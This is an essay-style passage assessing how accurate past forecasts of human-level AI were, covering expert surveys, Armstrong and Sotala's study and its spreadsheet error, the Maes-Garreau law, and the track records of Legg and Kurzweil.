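| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 72 people from AGI conferences | 2040 | 15 years late | 10 years early |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 43 people from a philosophy of AI conference | 2048 | 23 years late | 2 years early |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 26 Greek AI researchers | 2050 | 25 years late | Same year |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 29 of the most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 25 years late | Same year |
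| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine-learning researchers, asked about all tasks | 2061 | 36 years late | 11 years late |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine-learning researchers, asked about all occupations | 2138 | 113 years late | 88 years late |

The median forecast of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2050. AI Impacts lists 2040 for them, but that is the median for all four groups combined.

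Kruel's interviewees came closest by the loose standard. By the strict standard, the most-cited authors did better than the people from the AGI conferences, but only if the 2026 panel is right. The AGI group's date was ten years earlier, so that group will turn out to be closer if a machine that meets the strict standard arrives before 2045.

The absence of human-level AI so far is almost no evidence about which group was right. The AGI group gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. If their probability rose evenly in between, they gave it about a 19% chance of arriving by 2026. On the same assumption, the most-cited authors, with 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050, gave it about 13%. Its absence was therefore less than 1.1 times as likely under the most-cited authors' forecast (87%) as under the AGI group's (81%).

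Some of the spread in the table comes from the wording of the questions. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI has reached that level in much of mathematics and programming but not in laboratory science, so 2035 may prove a good answer to his question. The AI@50 voters were asked about a much harder milestone, machines that could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty of the 123 said it would never happen.

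Müller and Bostrom gave every group they surveyed the same definition of human-level AI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AGI enthusiasts' date for a 50% chance of such a machine was only ten years from the most-cited authors' date. The two groups differed by two years on the date for a 10% chance and by five on the date for a 90% chance. The real gap may have been wider, since 65% of the AGI group replied and only 29% of the most-cited authors did, and people who think AI is far off may be less inclined to answer a survey about it.

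They disagreed more about what would happen next. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of such a machine, and the median author gave 50%. When asked which approaches might contribute most to building one, 46% of the AGI group chose copying a whole brain in software, but none of the authors did. So far the authors have been right about brain copying. Otherwise the four groups gave similar answers, and all of them underrated neural networks and large datasets, the approaches that worked. Overall, 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets.

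Robin Hanson made the most pessimistic estimate of the time. He informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years. Most said 10% or less, which implies another two centuries at the same pace. The method was reasonable, since people know more about their field's past than its future. But it assumes steady progress, and progress in language and image recognition sped up soon afterwards.

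### How the machine-learning researchers did

The researchers surveyed in 2016 worked on the methods that later succeeded, so they should have had an advantage, but their answers to the main question were unstable. They gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same event, the figure was 122 years. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Many had probably never settled on a date before the survey.

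The researchers' forecasts for 32 narrower tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved ten of them by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have made the score worse.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers foresaw how much progress there would be but had little idea which tasks it would come in. Levermore's rounding slightly hurts their score, so they may have known a bit more about this than their score suggests. He found that progress was faster than they expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

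Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. By the following year, AI had achieved nine tasks sooner than respondents expected and none later, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. ChatGPT alone achieved five of them three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019.

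Alexander suspects that the good result of 2016 was partly luck. In both 2016 and 2022, people predicted that easy-sounding tasks were about three years away, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The middling tasks were five to ten years away in 2016, but by 2022 they were months away or already done. This resembles Hal Finney's complaint about the Extropians, but it concerns mainstream forecasters.

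The forecasts for the hard tasks were badly wrong. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, well above the best student's score. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top journals in about 2059. It did so in 2026, though people still chose most of the problems. The AGI-09 respondents had forecast Nobel-quality science for 2045, which was also too late but about fourteen years closer.

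The machine-learning researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, nearly forty years before they expected AI to prove the theorems. So they made the same mistake as Moravec about which abilities would come first, more than twenty years later and with much better evidence.

AI researchers have since moved towards the enthusiasts' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives their median date for machines that can do every task as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The 2047 date is seven years from the one the AGI group gave in 2012, even though the researchers were forecasting a stricter milestone. This change of opinion doesn't establish that the enthusiasts' forecasts were accurate.

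Even recently, experts have been slow to adjust their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November 2026. That gives the 81% forecasts a Brier score of about 0.04 and the 30% forecasts a score of 0.49, where lower is better.

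### A study of 95 predictions, and its error

People who cite the poor record of AI forecasters often rely on Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years.

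Forecasters most often predicted a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that the two men attributed to experts, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 they attributed to amateurs. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. The two men concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs'.

That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a date, and marked those who relied on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were therefore counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as amateurs when they did.

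In the post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. He argued that the case against expert forecasts still stood because the experts contradicted one another, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists find that people rarely develop expertise at tasks of this kind. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since only fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed and most of the rest were not yet due.

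Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had really made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The enthusiasts seem to have been the most likely to say human-level AI was "about twenty years" away, though the samples are small. They also gave earlier dates. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else.

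A forecaster who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right. As a forecast of when a machine could pass for human in conversation, it was wrong in 1970 but right in 2005. The study could show that "twenty years" was a popular forecast, but not that it was wrong when enthusiasts made it in the 2000s.

### A few circles wrote most of the record

In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Singularity Institute, looked at who made the predictions in a later version of the same collection. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he counted came from three sources. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians', and 23 from Kruel's interviews.

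He attributed this partly to who was searching. The collectors worked for the institute. Its website, LessWrong, had published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder, Yudkowsky, was one of the mailing-list futurists. Searchers from another circle might have found different forecasts. The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three rely on the growth of computing power.

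Most of the polls put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but they were not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Grace (*A summary of AI surveys*, 2015) suspected that the polls agreed largely because their respondents talk to one another and have heard the same well-known forecasts. The AGI-09 and 2011 groups overlapped, and Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two of their groups in both.

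Sceptics also choose their examples selectively. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. People still repeat this as proof that the field was foolish, though Minsky denied having said it. Few people quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted two years later. Only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

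### Did they hope to live to see it?

Some critics explain the enthusiasts' dates by their fear of death. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab plotted the dates by which people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers against the years in which those people would turn seventy, and the dates matched. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalised this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007. Under his law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the predictor's own lifetime.

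The evidence was poor. Maes never wrote up her talk or kept her data, so Kelly collected predicted dates for the Singularity himself. Only half of them fell before the predictor's death, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. Critics pointed out that he had reduced ranges to single years, sometimes badly. His chart gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond, and it gave the bottom of a range for Yudkowsky. His search for the word "Singularity" also missed people who expected superhuman AI long after their deaths but called it something else.

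The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only twelve, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and about 18% would do so by chance if the gaps were spread evenly over thirty years on either side. If the law held, older people should also predict much shorter waits for AI, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

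The best-known forecasters don't fit the law well either. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and Vinge would have been about 73 in the middle of his range, as the law predicts. But Yudkowsky would have been 29 at his 2008 Singularity, Legg will be in his fifties in 2028 and Bostrom will be 60 in 2033. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for events that could directly save someone's life, which human-level AI might not do. Maes had plotted predictions of one such event, copying a mind into a computer.

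### Skill or luck

With this many forecasts, some will be right by chance. If 95 dates were spread evenly over the century from 2000, nearly five would fall in any five-year period, and the people who chose the right period would look far-sighted. Some people also made several forecasts. Yudkowsky gave three dates within three years (about 2025, 2008 and 2020), and a sympathetic writer could later cite any of them.

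Later events also affect which forecasters become well known. People quote Legg and Kurzweil today because AI advanced quickly after 2022. If progress had stalled, people would probably be quoting the fifty voters at AI@50 who said "never".

One sign of skill is a predicted date that doesn't change much as new evidence comes in, though a stubborn forecaster may also keep the same date. I. J. Good changed his. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, sixteen years away, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, twenty-four years away, give or take ten years.

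A correct forecast is better evidence of skill if the forecaster gave reasons that also turned out to be right. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish steady work, whose pace people can estimate fairly well, from new insights, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose timing they cannot predict. A forecast that AI will come when computers reach a certain speed treats AI as steady work, so it is only as good as the argument that no new insight is needed.

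The most useful evidence is a series of dated intermediate milestones, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, which most AI forecasters never did.

Shane Legg does fairly well by these standards. He has kept his dates since 1999, and in a 2011 interview with Kruel he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, seven years earlier than the median in Kruel's interviews. His reasons held up fairly well too, since machine learning did supply the missing algorithm, although he did not foresee the role of text. He also predicted an intermediate step, a "proto-AGI" within eight years of the end of 2011, and it took a little over ten. If the rest of his forecast slips in the same proportion, his 50% date moves from 2028 to about 2033. But he may just have been lucky to get that one step nearly right.

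Kurzweil has made far more intermediate predictions that can be checked. He has kept to his 2029 date for the Turing test, which he called "key (and consistent)". He was right to rely on growing computing power, but wrong about its pace and wrong to expect the software to come from brain scans. His predictions for 2019 mostly failed, though those about software did better than the rest. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will deserve credit for the date and for his faith in hardware, but in 2019 his record gave little reason to trust that date.
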